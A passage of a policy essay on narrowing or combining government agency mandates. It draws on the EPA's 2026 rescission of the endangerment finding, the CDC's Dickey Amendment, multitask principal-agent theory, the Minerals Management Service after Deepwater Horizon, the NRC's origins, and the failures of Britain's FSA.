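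In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six of the nine justices agreed that the EPA lacked authority for the plan. They relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute, "in certain extraordinary cases". Such cases typically involve a power of great economic and political importance that the agency has newly discovered in an old law and that would transform its role. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Court had never before invoked the doctrine by name, although it cited a line of earlier cases.

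*West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers About Major Questions*, published by the Cato Institute, describes the decision as a warning to courts about agencies that use old statutes for far-reaching new programs. It also criticizes the opinion for giving lower courts little guidance about when a question is major. Agency officials who cannot tell where the limit of their authority lies may stay well inside it.

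The decision restricted how the EPA could regulate power plants, but it did not remove the agency's authority over greenhouse gases, which was not at issue before the Court.

### The rescission of the endangerment finding

On the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding. On February 18, 2026, the EPA published a final rule that rescinded the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. GAO's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* gives April 20 as the effective date. The agency's 2025 proposal had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, citing a report by five scientists the Energy Department had recruited. In January 2026, a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees in its handling of the group. The final rule dropped the argument about uncertain science.

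The remaining arguments mainly concern the mandate. The EPA now reads section 202(a) as covering only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure. It also argues that it must weigh cost and effectiveness before finding any danger, and that American vehicles contribute too little to matter (0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100, according to its modeling). Finally, it treats greenhouse gas rules for cars as a major question that Congress has not clearly addressed. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court never reviewed the 2009 finding itself, and that the Court has since overturned several of the agency's climate rules.

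Kranz and colleagues reply that the Court rejected nearly the same arguments in a 2007 case about the same section of the statute. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision. In 2014 the justices described greenhouse gas standards for vehicles as a "modest step", which makes it hard to argue that the standards transform the agency. Congress has also passed laws that assume the EPA can regulate methane from oil and gas.

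Under existing precedent, the challengers have the better argument about vehicles, but it is harder to predict whether they will win. *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, an article from Georgetown's law school, notes that none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

An agency's choice of legal argument has mattered more since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Before that decision, courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, so each administration could adopt its own. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. The rescission began as an executive priority, which the next president could normally reverse. But if the courts accept the EPA's reading of section 202(a), no later administration could return to the old one without a new act of Congress.

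The EPA's treatment of power plants shows the difference between repealing a rule and denying the authority to make one. On September 14, 2026, it repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards, mainly because they relied on technology that it considered unavailable at the necessary scale and pace. A later administration could judge the technology differently. On the same day, the agency proposed to repeal all the remaining standards, arguing that Congress never gave it authority over these emissions. The EPA (2026) estimated that the repeal would save up to $310 billion, but that the proposal would save only $370 million in compliance costs over twenty years. The proposal therefore matters mostly for its legal effect, which would be to narrow the agency's mandate.

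Seventeen public health and environmental organizations challenged the vehicle rule on the day it was published, and 24 states followed in March. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join the case on the EPA's side. The parties argued for months over preliminary questions, including whether to suspend the rule (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). Some challengers wanted the court to wait while the EPA considered their complaint that the public never had a chance to comment on modeling the agency had relied on. By mid-August 2026 the docket listed no ruling on whether the rescission was lawful. Health and environmental groups sued over the power plant repeal in September (Gopal, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*, 2026), and 21 states and four cities filed their own suit on October 1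 (Plumer, *States Sue Over Trump's Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*, 2026).

### Gun-injury research at the CDC

The EPA case is about what the law allows. The Dickey Amendment of 1996 left the CDC's legal authority almost unchanged, but the agency's research on gun violence largely stopped anyway.

In the early 1990s the CDC's injury center paid for studies of gun injuries as a public health problem. One of the best known, a 1993 paper by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared households where a homicide had occurred with similar households nearby. It found that keeping a gun at home was associated with 2.7 times the risk of a homicide there. The National Rifle Association considered such research political and campaigned to close the injury center. Critics had some evidence of the center's motives, because Mark Rosenberg, who became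 its director, had told a journalist in 1994 that he wanted Americans to change how they saw guns, as they had with cigarettes.

Congress kept the center open but attached a rider to the spending law for fiscal 1997. The rider barred the center from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It became known as the Dickey Amendment, after Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas. Congress also set aside $2.6 million of the center's budget for research on traumatic brain injury, the same amount the CDC had spent on gun-injury research the year before.

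The wording prohibited advocacy and did not mention research. But the act did not define "promote", and a study linking guns to a higher risk of death could easily look like an argument for gun control. Congress had also just cut the agency's budget by the exact cost of the research. Officials had little to gain from testing the rider's limits and could lose the whole center, so they mostly stopped funding the work. This fits Wilson's view that executives avoid tasks that bring them political enemies. In 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the CDC was asking researchers it funded to give notice of any forthcoming study involving firearms, and was passing the information to the National Rifle Association. Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, in the spending law for fiscal 2012.

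The campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns estimated in *Access Denied* (2013) that the CDC's funding for gun-injury research had fallen by 96% since the mid-1990s, and that academic publishing on gun violence had fallen by 60% between 1996 and 2010. In a more careful comparison, published in *JAMA* in 2017, David Stark and Nigam Shah used the number of deaths from each of 30 leading causes to predict how much federal funding and how many publications each cause would attract from 2004 to 2015. Gun violence received 1.6% of the predicted funding and 4.5% of the predicted publications.

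These figures do not isolate the effect of the amendment. Gun homicides fell sharply after 1993, which may have reduced interest in the subject. Stark and Shah's comparison also begins eight years after the amendment, so it cannot show how much of the gap existed before. The CDC's contribution had always been small, but the agency was an important source of grants in a field with few others, and young researchers are unlikely to choose a subject that the main public health agency avoids. The amendment and the lost money probably reduced research considerably, but the exact size of the reduction is unknown.

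The rider was hard to reverse in practice. Dickey changed his mind, and in 2012 he joined Rosenberg in calling for more research. After the school shooting at Sandy Hook, President Obama instructed the CDC in January 2013 to study gun violence, but Congress did not provide the $10 million he requested, and the agency did little. In 2018 a statement accompanying the spending law noted the health secretary's view that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence, but this did not bring research back on any scale. For fiscal 2020 Congress appropriated $25 million, half for the CDC and half for the NIH, and the CDC awarded new grants in September 2020. Congress provided the same amount each year through fiscal 2024.

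Congress did not repeal the amendment that had supposedly prevented the research during this time. An instruction from the president and an official clarification had both failed to restart the research, and it resumed only after Congress appropriated money for it. This suggests that the money, and the political approval that came with it, mattered more than the amendment's text.

### Arguments for and against narrowing

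People who favor narrowing usually first argue for democratic authorization. They say that voters cannot remove an agency's staff, so large new policies should come from the legislature, and an agency without legal authority should stop even if its work is useful. The Dickey Amendment meets this standard fairly well, because elected representatives voted for it and renewed it every year. However, they voted for a ban on advocacy, and the effect was much closer to a ban on research. Voters had difficulty holding anyone responsible, because members of Congress could point to the text and deny that they had stopped any studies, while CDC officials could blame Congress.

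The EPA's rescission is harder to justify by the same standard. Congress has not amended section 202(a) to exclude greenhouse gases in the 17 years since the finding. If an agency should not reinterpret an old statute to gain a large power, it is hard to see why it should be free to do so to give one up. Supporters can answer that the president who ordered the review was elected, and that no agency may keep a power it never lawfully had. The second answer is good if the EPA's reading of the law is correct, which is for the courts to decide.

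Neither case offers much support for the further argument that a smaller remit lets an agency concentrate. The CDC moved its $2.6 million from one kind of injury to another, and the center's remit on paper was as broad as before. The EPA emphasizes that the rescission does not change its rules on traditional pollutants, but this does not show that climate work had been holding those rules back. An agency gains focus only if the staff and money freed by narrowing go to its remaining work.

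Opponents of narrowing worry most about harms that no other body has the authority or budget to address. Gun injuries only partly fit this description. The Justice Department continued to fund some studies, the CDC still collected data on violent deaths, and California later funded its own research center. None of these fully replaced the CDC's grants, but they kept the field going until Congress restored the grants.

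Greenhouse gases could end up under less legal control. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) described a conflict between two parts of the administration. The EPA was disclaiming authority over these gases while the Justice Department was telling the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act made the EPA their primary regulator. The department was supporting oil companies that Boulder, Colorado, had sued for damages over climate change, and it argued that state courts should not hear such claims. It noted in a footnote that the EPA had not repealed its finding for power plants. Less than a month after the article appeared, the EPA proposed to give up its authority over greenhouse gases from those plants.

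The two positions are not quite contradictory. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Chemnick that the department could still argue that the Constitution reserves interstate and international matters to the federal government, even if it chooses not to act, though he thought this argument had become weaker. Former EPA administrators from both parties told the Court that states could take stronger action even if the agency used its powers fully. If the EPA and the oil companies both win, neither the agency nor state courts hearing claims like Boulder's could do much about these emissions. States could probably still regulate power plants within their own borders, but a national limit would need a new act of Congress. The Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on October 5, 2026, and Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*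 that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed.

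## What conflicting goals do to an agency's performance

The argument that a smaller remit would let an agency concentrate depends on goal conflict, in which doing more of one assigned task makes an agency do less of another, or do it worse. This happens when tasks compete for the same staff time, or when success at one undoes success at another. Having several tasks does not always produce such a conflict. For example, an inspector who checks food for two contaminants on the same visit can do the second check with little extra work.

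### The multitask model

The standard theory comes from two economists, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A principal, such as an employer or a legislature, gives an agent two tasks and rewards whatever results it can measure. Let e₁ and e₂ be the agent's effort on each task, C(e₁, e₂) the cost of that effort to the agent, and a₁ and a₂ the reward for each extra unit of measured effort. The agent works harder at each task until the next unit of effort costs as much as it earns:

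a₁ = ∂C/∂e₁ and a₂ = ∂C/∂e₂

The tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes additional effort on the other harder, which means ∂²C/∂e₁∂e₂ is positive. Suppose the principal can't measure the second task at all, so a₂ is zero. Raising a₁ then increases effort on the first task and reduces effort on the second. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any reward, because they enjoy it or think they should. A strong reward for one task draws time away from this work, which can happen even if the agent is neither lazy nor dishonest.

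They also worked out how large the reward for the measured task should be:

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task, and C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the second derivatives of the cost function. The agent's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Each extra unit of measured work displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work, so the term B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ in the numerator is the value of the unmeasured work the principal loses. If that loss is larger than B₁, the principal should not reward the first task at all, even if it can measure that task perfectly. This may be one reason most civil servants earn a fixed salary.

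### An agency with 100 staff-days

Suppose an agency has 100 staff-days to divide between issuing permits and preventing rare accidents. If it spends p days on permits and s days on prevention, the public gains 30√p from the permits and 40√s from the prevention, in arbitrary units. Because of the square roots, each extra day on a task adds less than the one before. The best division is 36 days on permits and 64 on prevention, which gives the public 180 + 320 = 500.

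The legislature can count permits every month but sees very little of the prevention. If the agency wants as much credit as possible and gets it only for permits, it spends all 100 days on permits and the public gets 300. Partial credit for prevention helps, but the agency still spends far too much time on permits.

| Share of prevention's value that earns credit | Days on permits | Days on prevention | Value to the public |
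|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| One quarter | 90 | 10 | 411 |
| One half | 69 | 31 | 471 |
| All | 36 | 64 | 500 |

Counting accidents would give the legislature little information about prevention, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that 64 days of prevention keep the chance of a serious accident at 1% a year, and that 10 days let it rise to 2%. The careful agency would have about a 90% chance of going a decade without a serious accident, compared with about 82% for the neglectful one, so a decade without one would give the legislature almost no evidence of which agency it had.

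### Biber's account of agencies with several goals

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to American federal agencies and predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with an easily measured one. Many agencies have such pairs of goals. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration has to encourage air transport and keep it safe, and the FDA has to give patients quick access to new drugs while keeping out dangerous ones. Congress has also given every agency general duties, such as considering the environmental effects of its decisions and reducing paperwork.

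Biber argues that this neglect can occur even if no industry has captured the agency and its officials want what Congress wants. Congress can't be certain of their motives, so it monitors and rewards what it can observe, and those rewards distort the officials' choices. Biber acknowledges that the model fits government less well than private business, because Congress cannot pay an agency by results. It has to use hearings, budgets and changes to the agency's jurisdiction, which are imprecise and take up politicians' time. The distortion is therefore probably weaker than in the example above, although budgets and public blame still depend on visible results.

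An agency could solve the problem itself by finding a way to measure the neglected goal, but Biber doubts that many will. Some goals are hard to measure, such as protecting rare animals that hide from people trying to count them. Agencies also recruit people who believe in the main mission, and they have little reason to develop figures that would show how it harms other goals.

Biber therefore looks at what Congress or the president could do from outside the agency. Congress could take back the difficult decisions, but it delegated them because it lacked the time to make them. It could split the agency, although this is often impractical when the tasks are closely connected. It could order the agency to collect better information about the neglected goal, but the staff might resist.

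The remaining options use a second agency as a check. Its power can range from only commenting on the first agency's decisions to blocking them. The Endangered Species Act, for instance, requires other federal agencies to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before they take actions that could drive a species to extinction, and private groups can sue to enforce this. Biber expects a stronger check to do more to ensure that the neglected goal gets a minimum of attention, but also to cause more delay and litigation.

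### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Case studies had long suggested that conflicting goals harm performance. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) tested this idea on 144 US agencies, using grades from the Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool. Carrigan matched 1,062 programs to these agencies and used only the part of each grade that measured whether a program had achieved its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. An agency counted as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one program of another kind.

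The 38 multiple-purpose regulators averaged 47.9 points. The 11 agencies that only regulated averaged 63.3, and the 95 that did not regulate averaged 56.2. After adjusting for each agency's funding and political leaning, Carrigan found that combining regulation with other work was associated with a score about 9.5 points lower, or 20% of the average multiple-purpose regulator's score. The gap was the same size when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department.

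Multiple-purpose regulators did about equally badly on their regulatory programs (49.0) and their other programs (48.2). Combining different kinds of work was not generally harmful, either. Carrigan ran the same test on six other types of program, including grants, loans and research, and only services provided directly by federal employees scored significantly lower when an agency combined them with something else. Neither finding fits the usual explanation that regulation suffers because an agency prefers its other work.

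The equal scores also don't fit the multitask model well, since it predicts that agencies will do well on the measured task at the expense of the unmeasured one. However, the grades are a poor test of that prediction, because examiners judged programs against stated goals, and a program could meet all of those while neglecting to prepare for a disaster that had not happened yet.

Carrigan tested whether confusion among staff explained the gap. He used surveys that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. In multiple-purpose regulators, 29.1% strongly agreed that they did, compared with 32.3% elsewhere. Accounting for these answers reduced the gap by about 14%, to 8.2 points. In the comparison within departments, the answers had almost no relation to performance. Confusion seems to explain only a small part of the gap, if any.

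The gap itself is uncertain, partly because the data include only eleven regulators with a single purpose. The White House budget office, under a Republican president, also gave higher grades to more conservative agencies. A difference in political leaning as large as the one between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points, more than the whole effect of combining functions. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning, but only with a rough measure based on surveys of experts.

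The study also compares different agencies over one period, and legislatures do not assign mandates at random, so it can't show that splitting an agency would raise its score. Newer performance estimates from Krause (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, could help because they cover 135 federal departments and agencies from 2002 to 2024, long enough to follow some of them through a change of mandate.

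### Supporting and restraining the same firms

In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse, and attributed this largely to one kind of conflict, in which an agency has to help and restrain the same people or firms. An agency with many programs is more likely to face this conflict. Its staff are then less sure what the priorities are, which partly explains the poorer results.

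If this is right, the number of tasks an agency has is a poor predictor of trouble. An agency that gives grants to universities and regulates chemical plants may have no serious conflict, while one that both promotes and polices chemical plants probably does. Carrigan advises reformers to concentrate on conflicts like the second agency's, and warns that the usual remedies have drawbacks. Putting one goal first means neglecting the others, as Britain's Financial Services Authority neglected the risks banks were taking while it concentrated on how they treated customers. Separating the goals can make it harder for staff to coordinate.

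Carrigan thinks a combined agency is sometimes better, mainly because it helps with coordination. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2018) uses a formal model to show that even competing missions can belong together if their tasks depend on each other. For example, two teams may want different things from the same oil field but need the same geological survey. In the model, some uncertainty among staff can also be useful if the agency is mistaken about which goal politicians value more, presumably because people who are unsure will keep working on both.

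### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw American offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. President Reagan's Interior Secretary, James Watt, created it in January 1982, partly to fix problems caused by an earlier division of responsibilities. The US Geological Survey had collected the royalties that companies owed on oil and gas from public land. An independent commission found that it collected them so badly that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year, and that some companies were taking oil without reporting it. Offshore, the Bureau of Land Management sold the leases and the Geological Survey supervised them afterward. The House Appropriations Committee complained that this arrangement had often led to neglect, duplication and turf wars.

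Watt gave the new agency all of this offshore work. The agency leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the royalties they owed, along with the royalties from public land onshore. By 2010 it had about 1,600 employees.

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had leased, killed 11 workers. The well released roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Politicians, journalists and research groups of very different political views soon agreed that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a reason to go easy on safety because it both collected oil royalties and regulated safety. They reasoned that strict regulation would slow production, and the government earned royalties only when companies produced oil. Critics added that the MMS was allowed to cover part of its budget with income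 from offshore leases.

The Interior Department's inspector general had also found evidence of misconduct, reporting in 2008 that employees in a royalty program had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies. A month after the explosion, the inspector general reported that staff in the Lake Charles, Louisiana, office, which oversaw drilling in the Gulf, had accepted hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sporting events, although the practice had stopped in 2007.

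The explanation fits the multitask model well, since the accounts show leases and royalties every year but not the blowouts that never happened. But Carrigan found that the part about royalties does not match how the agency worked. Most of the royalty staff were accountants and auditors near Denver, while most of the offshore staff were engineers and scientists on the Gulf coast. In September 2008, 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. Under 1% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Louisiana and 56% in Colorado. Only a few senior officials supervised both groups.

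Before the disaster, reviewers had criticized the two groups for too little contact. In 2008, for example, the Government Accountability Office found that the offshore staff didn't pass on companies' corrections to their production figures. The royalty staff often could not check the payments until years later. The budget argument is also weak. According to Carrigan and Poole, the income came from leases not yet producing oil, so the MMS would have gained money by delaying production.

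The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss, because the same division did both. Combining them was practical, since one environmental study could help staff decide where to lease, on what terms, and how to regulate the drilling. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement made it easier for the agency to favor development over safety, but puts more weight on the politicians and voters who wanted development. Carrigan (2017), the book that grew out of the dissertation, also concludes that a combined agency can still be the better choice.

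A Cato Institute review of the book describes some of this pressure. Congress nearly abolished the MMS a little over a decade after it began. In 1995 Congress passed a law to encourage deepwater drilling, and the agency's growing revenue then helped secure its future.

On this evidence, collecting royalties probably did little to weaken safety regulation, but combining safety with leasing may well have weakened it. A separate safety agency would have faced much of the same political pressure, but it would have had its own director and budget, making it easier for outsiders to notice if safety was getting lower priority.

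### The split and the merger of 2026

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the breakup of the MMS on May 19, 2010, a month after the explosion. The royalty staff became a separate office by that October, which was easy because they already worked almost independently. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011 because the two staffs shared so much work. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections and enforcement.

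This separation lasted less than 15 years. In July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that combined the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps royalty collection in its own office to avoid conflicts of interest. The main reason it gives for the merger is efficiency. The bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff, although many of their offices were already in the same places. The department says the safety rules it introduced after the disaster remain in force.

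The Interior Department also maintains that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to failures by companies, not to how the MMS was organized. But according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, reviews by the department itself and by a presidential commission also called for fundamental reforms, including the separation of oversight. The two conclusions are compatible, since a company can cause an accident that a better regulator would have prevented.

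The merger keeps royalties separate from safety, although Carrigan found little sign of harmful conflict between them, and combines leasing with safety, even though conflict there was more likely. Leasing and safety staff also most need to coordinate with each other, so the department's argument about efficiency has some force. Much will depend on how the new agency works internally. The order gives its director nine months to settle the structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on changes to inspections.

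The agency may have to do this with fewer people while taking on more work. The administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while adding critical mineral leasing to their duties, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, published by Rep. Huffman's office. In the earlier example, this would be like having 80 staff-days instead of 100, with another kind of permit to count. Several Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the plan.

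### From the Atomic Energy Commission to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress separated promotion from safety much earlier in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to license its reactors and keep them safe. The AEC had to support and restrain the same companies, which is the kind of conflict Carrigan considers most harmful. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners still ran the whole agency.

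Public confidence fell in the early 1970s, when hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the systems would work. Congress abolished the commission with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and another agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over developing nuclear technology.

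The regulator's behavior did not change quickly after the split. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude and had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and a new statute could not change their habits right away. Still, the NRC no longer had an official duty to help the industry grow, and Carrigan and Poole use it as an example of an agency that mainly regulates. Japan, by contrast, kept its nuclear safety agency in the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima meltdown of 2011.

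In later decades, critics most often complained that the NRC was too slow and cautious. People would blame the commission heavily for an accident but very little for a reactor that was never built because of delays. The multitask model applies here too, but with speed as the neglected goal. If a country burns more coal because it has fewer reactors, more people die from air pollution, but hardly anyone will trace those deaths to a licensing delay.

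Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. The statement the commission adopted in January 2025 still begins with public health and safety, but it now describes the NRC's work as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. In May 2025 President Trump went further, directing the NRC by executive order to rewrite its regulations and set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors.

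These changes do not recreate the AEC, because the NRC still doesn't develop reactors or pay anyone to build them. Some shift toward speed was also reasonable if the NRC had been giving too little weight to the harm from delay. The deadlines are more worrying than the mission statement. Anyone can check whether the NRC decided an application within 18 months, but it is much harder to check whether its engineers examined the design properly, so staff under pressure are likely to save time on the examination. Biber's work suggests that a second body can reduce this risk, and the NRC has long had one in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that reviews applications. But the same executive order told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum.

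## Merging and splitting financial supervisors

Governments have merged and split financial supervisors far more often than they have regulators of nuclear power or offshore drilling, so researchers can compare dozens of countries as well as study single failures. These supervisors do two kinds of work. Prudential supervision aims to keep firms solvent, for instance by checking that a bank has enough capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) and enough liquidity (cash or assets it can sell quickly when depositors want their money back). Conduct supervision concerns how firms treat their customers, such as whether a salesperson explained the charges on a pension.

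Keeping banks solvent and protecting their customers sometimes conflict. Profits from overcharging customers add to a bank's capital, and an order to compensate those customers reduces it. The two goals can also support each other, because a bank that earns its money by misleading people may lose that income suddenly.

Most countries use some version of these designs:

| Design | Who checks solvency | Who checks the treatment of customers | Example |
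|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral | A separate agency for each industry, such as banking or insurance | Usually the same agencies | Spain |
| Single regulator | One agency for all industries | The same agency | Britain, 2001–2013 |
| Twin peaks | One agency for all industries | A second agency for all industries | Australia since 1998 |

*Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) sets out the arguments for merging sectoral agencies. One agency can see all the risks in a group that owns both a bank and an insurer. Firms can't move a product to whichever subsidiary has the most lenient supervisor, and officials can't blame another agency when something goes wrong. But a merged agency may be too large to manage, and its staff may not know which goal comes first. Customers of an insurer might also expect the protection that governments give to bank depositors. The twin peaks model,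 which Michael Taylor proposed in a 1995 pamphlet of that name, keeps the merger across industries but gives each goal its own agency.

### Britain's single regulator and Northern Rock

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government decided to replace ten supervisors with one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over banking supervision from the Bank of England in 1998 and received its full powers in December 2001. Its statute set four objectives: confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, protection of consumers, and less financial crime. None mentioned keeping banks solvent, although doing so served at least two of them. Parliament did not add a financial stability objective until 2010. The statute also required the FSA to consider Britain's competitive position.

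In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalized the bank five months later. In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported on its supervision of the bank. According to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, they found that too few people had worked on the bank and that supervisors had kept no record of some key meetings. The team had also paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened. In more than two and a half years, it had held only eight of the scheduled meetings that the FSA was supposed to use to monitor a large firm. Three departments had been responsible for the bank in turn, and managers had extended the period between full assessments to three years.

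Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, thought it impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The board did not question the FSA's general approach, and the announcement in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* confirmed its support for regulation by broad principles, which left the main responsibility to each firm's own managers. On this view, the FSA's policy was sound but it had carried the policy out badly.

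### The failure of RBS

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) concluded that the supervisory policy itself was at fault, which differed from the Northern Rock auditors' conclusion. RBS's supervisors had held 83 scheduled meetings with the bank from 2005 to 2007 and had mostly done what their managers expected of them.

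The same FSA team, and sometimes the same person, was responsible for both the soundness of RBS and its treatment of customers. In January 2005 the team had seven members, including the manager, for a bank that would employ 226,400 people by the end of 2007. The FSA then merged the team with the one for Barclays under a strategy of "fewer, better staff". By October 2007, when RBS and its partners completed their takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, the equivalent of four and a half people were supervising RBS, compared with 23 in June 2011.

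Much of the team's time went to Treating Customers Fairly, a program the FSA had launched after a series of mis-selling scandals. The FSA's leaders had similar priorities. From January 2006 to July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics the board discussed related to the soundness of banks, as did one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports and five of the 229 items from the director responsible for the big retail banks. The minutes were brief, and some directors remembered discussing banking risks informally, but they had considered those risks manageable. This fits the multitask model, since complaints about mis-selling are much easier to see than a bank's weaknesses.

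The FSA also gave well-behaved firms a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision. RBS received one in 2006 and again in 2007, and the number of problems that supervisors told it to fix fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007.

### How much of the failure came from breadth

The FSA's reviewers thought its double mandate had created a danger that it would neglect bank soundness whenever markets seemed calm. But they also described problems that a narrower agency would have had. In 2006 and 2007 the FSA's prudential specialists spent much of their time approving banks' risk models under Basel II, the new international capital rules. This was prudential work, but it did nothing to make RBS safer, because the rules required far too little capital. Under the later Basel III rules, a bank like RBS needs core capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets in normal times. By the same measure,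 RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007.

Politicians wanted light supervision as well. Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised in 2005 "not just a light touch but a limited touch". When Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that the FSA was holding back business, its chairman replied that it had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The reviewers were almost certain that a proposal for stricter capital rules before the crisis would have met widespread complaints about harm to London's competitiveness.

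The takeover of ABN AMRO exposed a gap in the FSA's powers. RBS did not need the agency's approval to buy another bank, and splitting the agency would not have changed that. FSA staff never properly assessed whether the deal's risks were acceptable. They paid more attention to which country's regulator would take the lead if Barclays, the rival bidder, won.

The Dutch experience is another reason to be cautious about blaming the single-regulator design. The Netherlands had adopted twin peaks by 2004, yet in October 2008 its government had to put €10 billion into ING, a bank and insurer. A purely prudential agency in Britain would probably have noticed RBS's weaknesses earlier, but with the same capital rules and politicians, it might well have let the bank keep growing.

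### The split of 2013

The coalition government that took office in 2010 decided within weeks to break up the FSA. In his *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, a response to the RBS report, Hoban complained that the FSA had too much to do, from the soundness of major banks to the conduct of some 25,000 intermediaries, which is an argument for splitting. He also complained that the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for risks to the whole system, so in practice nobody took it, which is an argument for merging. The reform involved some splitting and some merging.

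On April 1, 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) took over supervising the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. It began as a subsidiary of the Bank of England and became part of the Bank itself in 2017. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over supervising conduct at all financial firms, as well as the solvency of the many smaller firms outside the PRA's remit. A new committee at the Bank monitors risks to the whole financial system. The law also lets the PRA order the FCA not to take an action that could threaten financial stability, for instance by bankrupting a large bank.

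Before the PRA formally opened, the Treasury Committee already saw "early encouraging signs" that PRA staff were relying more on judgment, according to UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO*. No British bank of RBS's size has failed since, but banks also have far more capital than they did in 2007, so it is hard to say how much the split contributed.

An agency can still miss a failure in its own field, as the FCA did with London Capital & Finance. The firm, which sold high-risk bonds to the public, collapsed in January 2019, owing £237 million to more than 11,000 people. The FCA had authorized the firm, but the bonds were outside its remit. Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge who investigated for the government, found that FCA staff had paid too little attention to the firm's business outside that remit, even though the firm was using its FCA authorization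 to reassure buyers.

### Comparisons across countries

Britain is one case, and its government changed several things at once. Statistical comparisons cover many more countries, but they have not clearly shown whether merged or separate supervisors work better.

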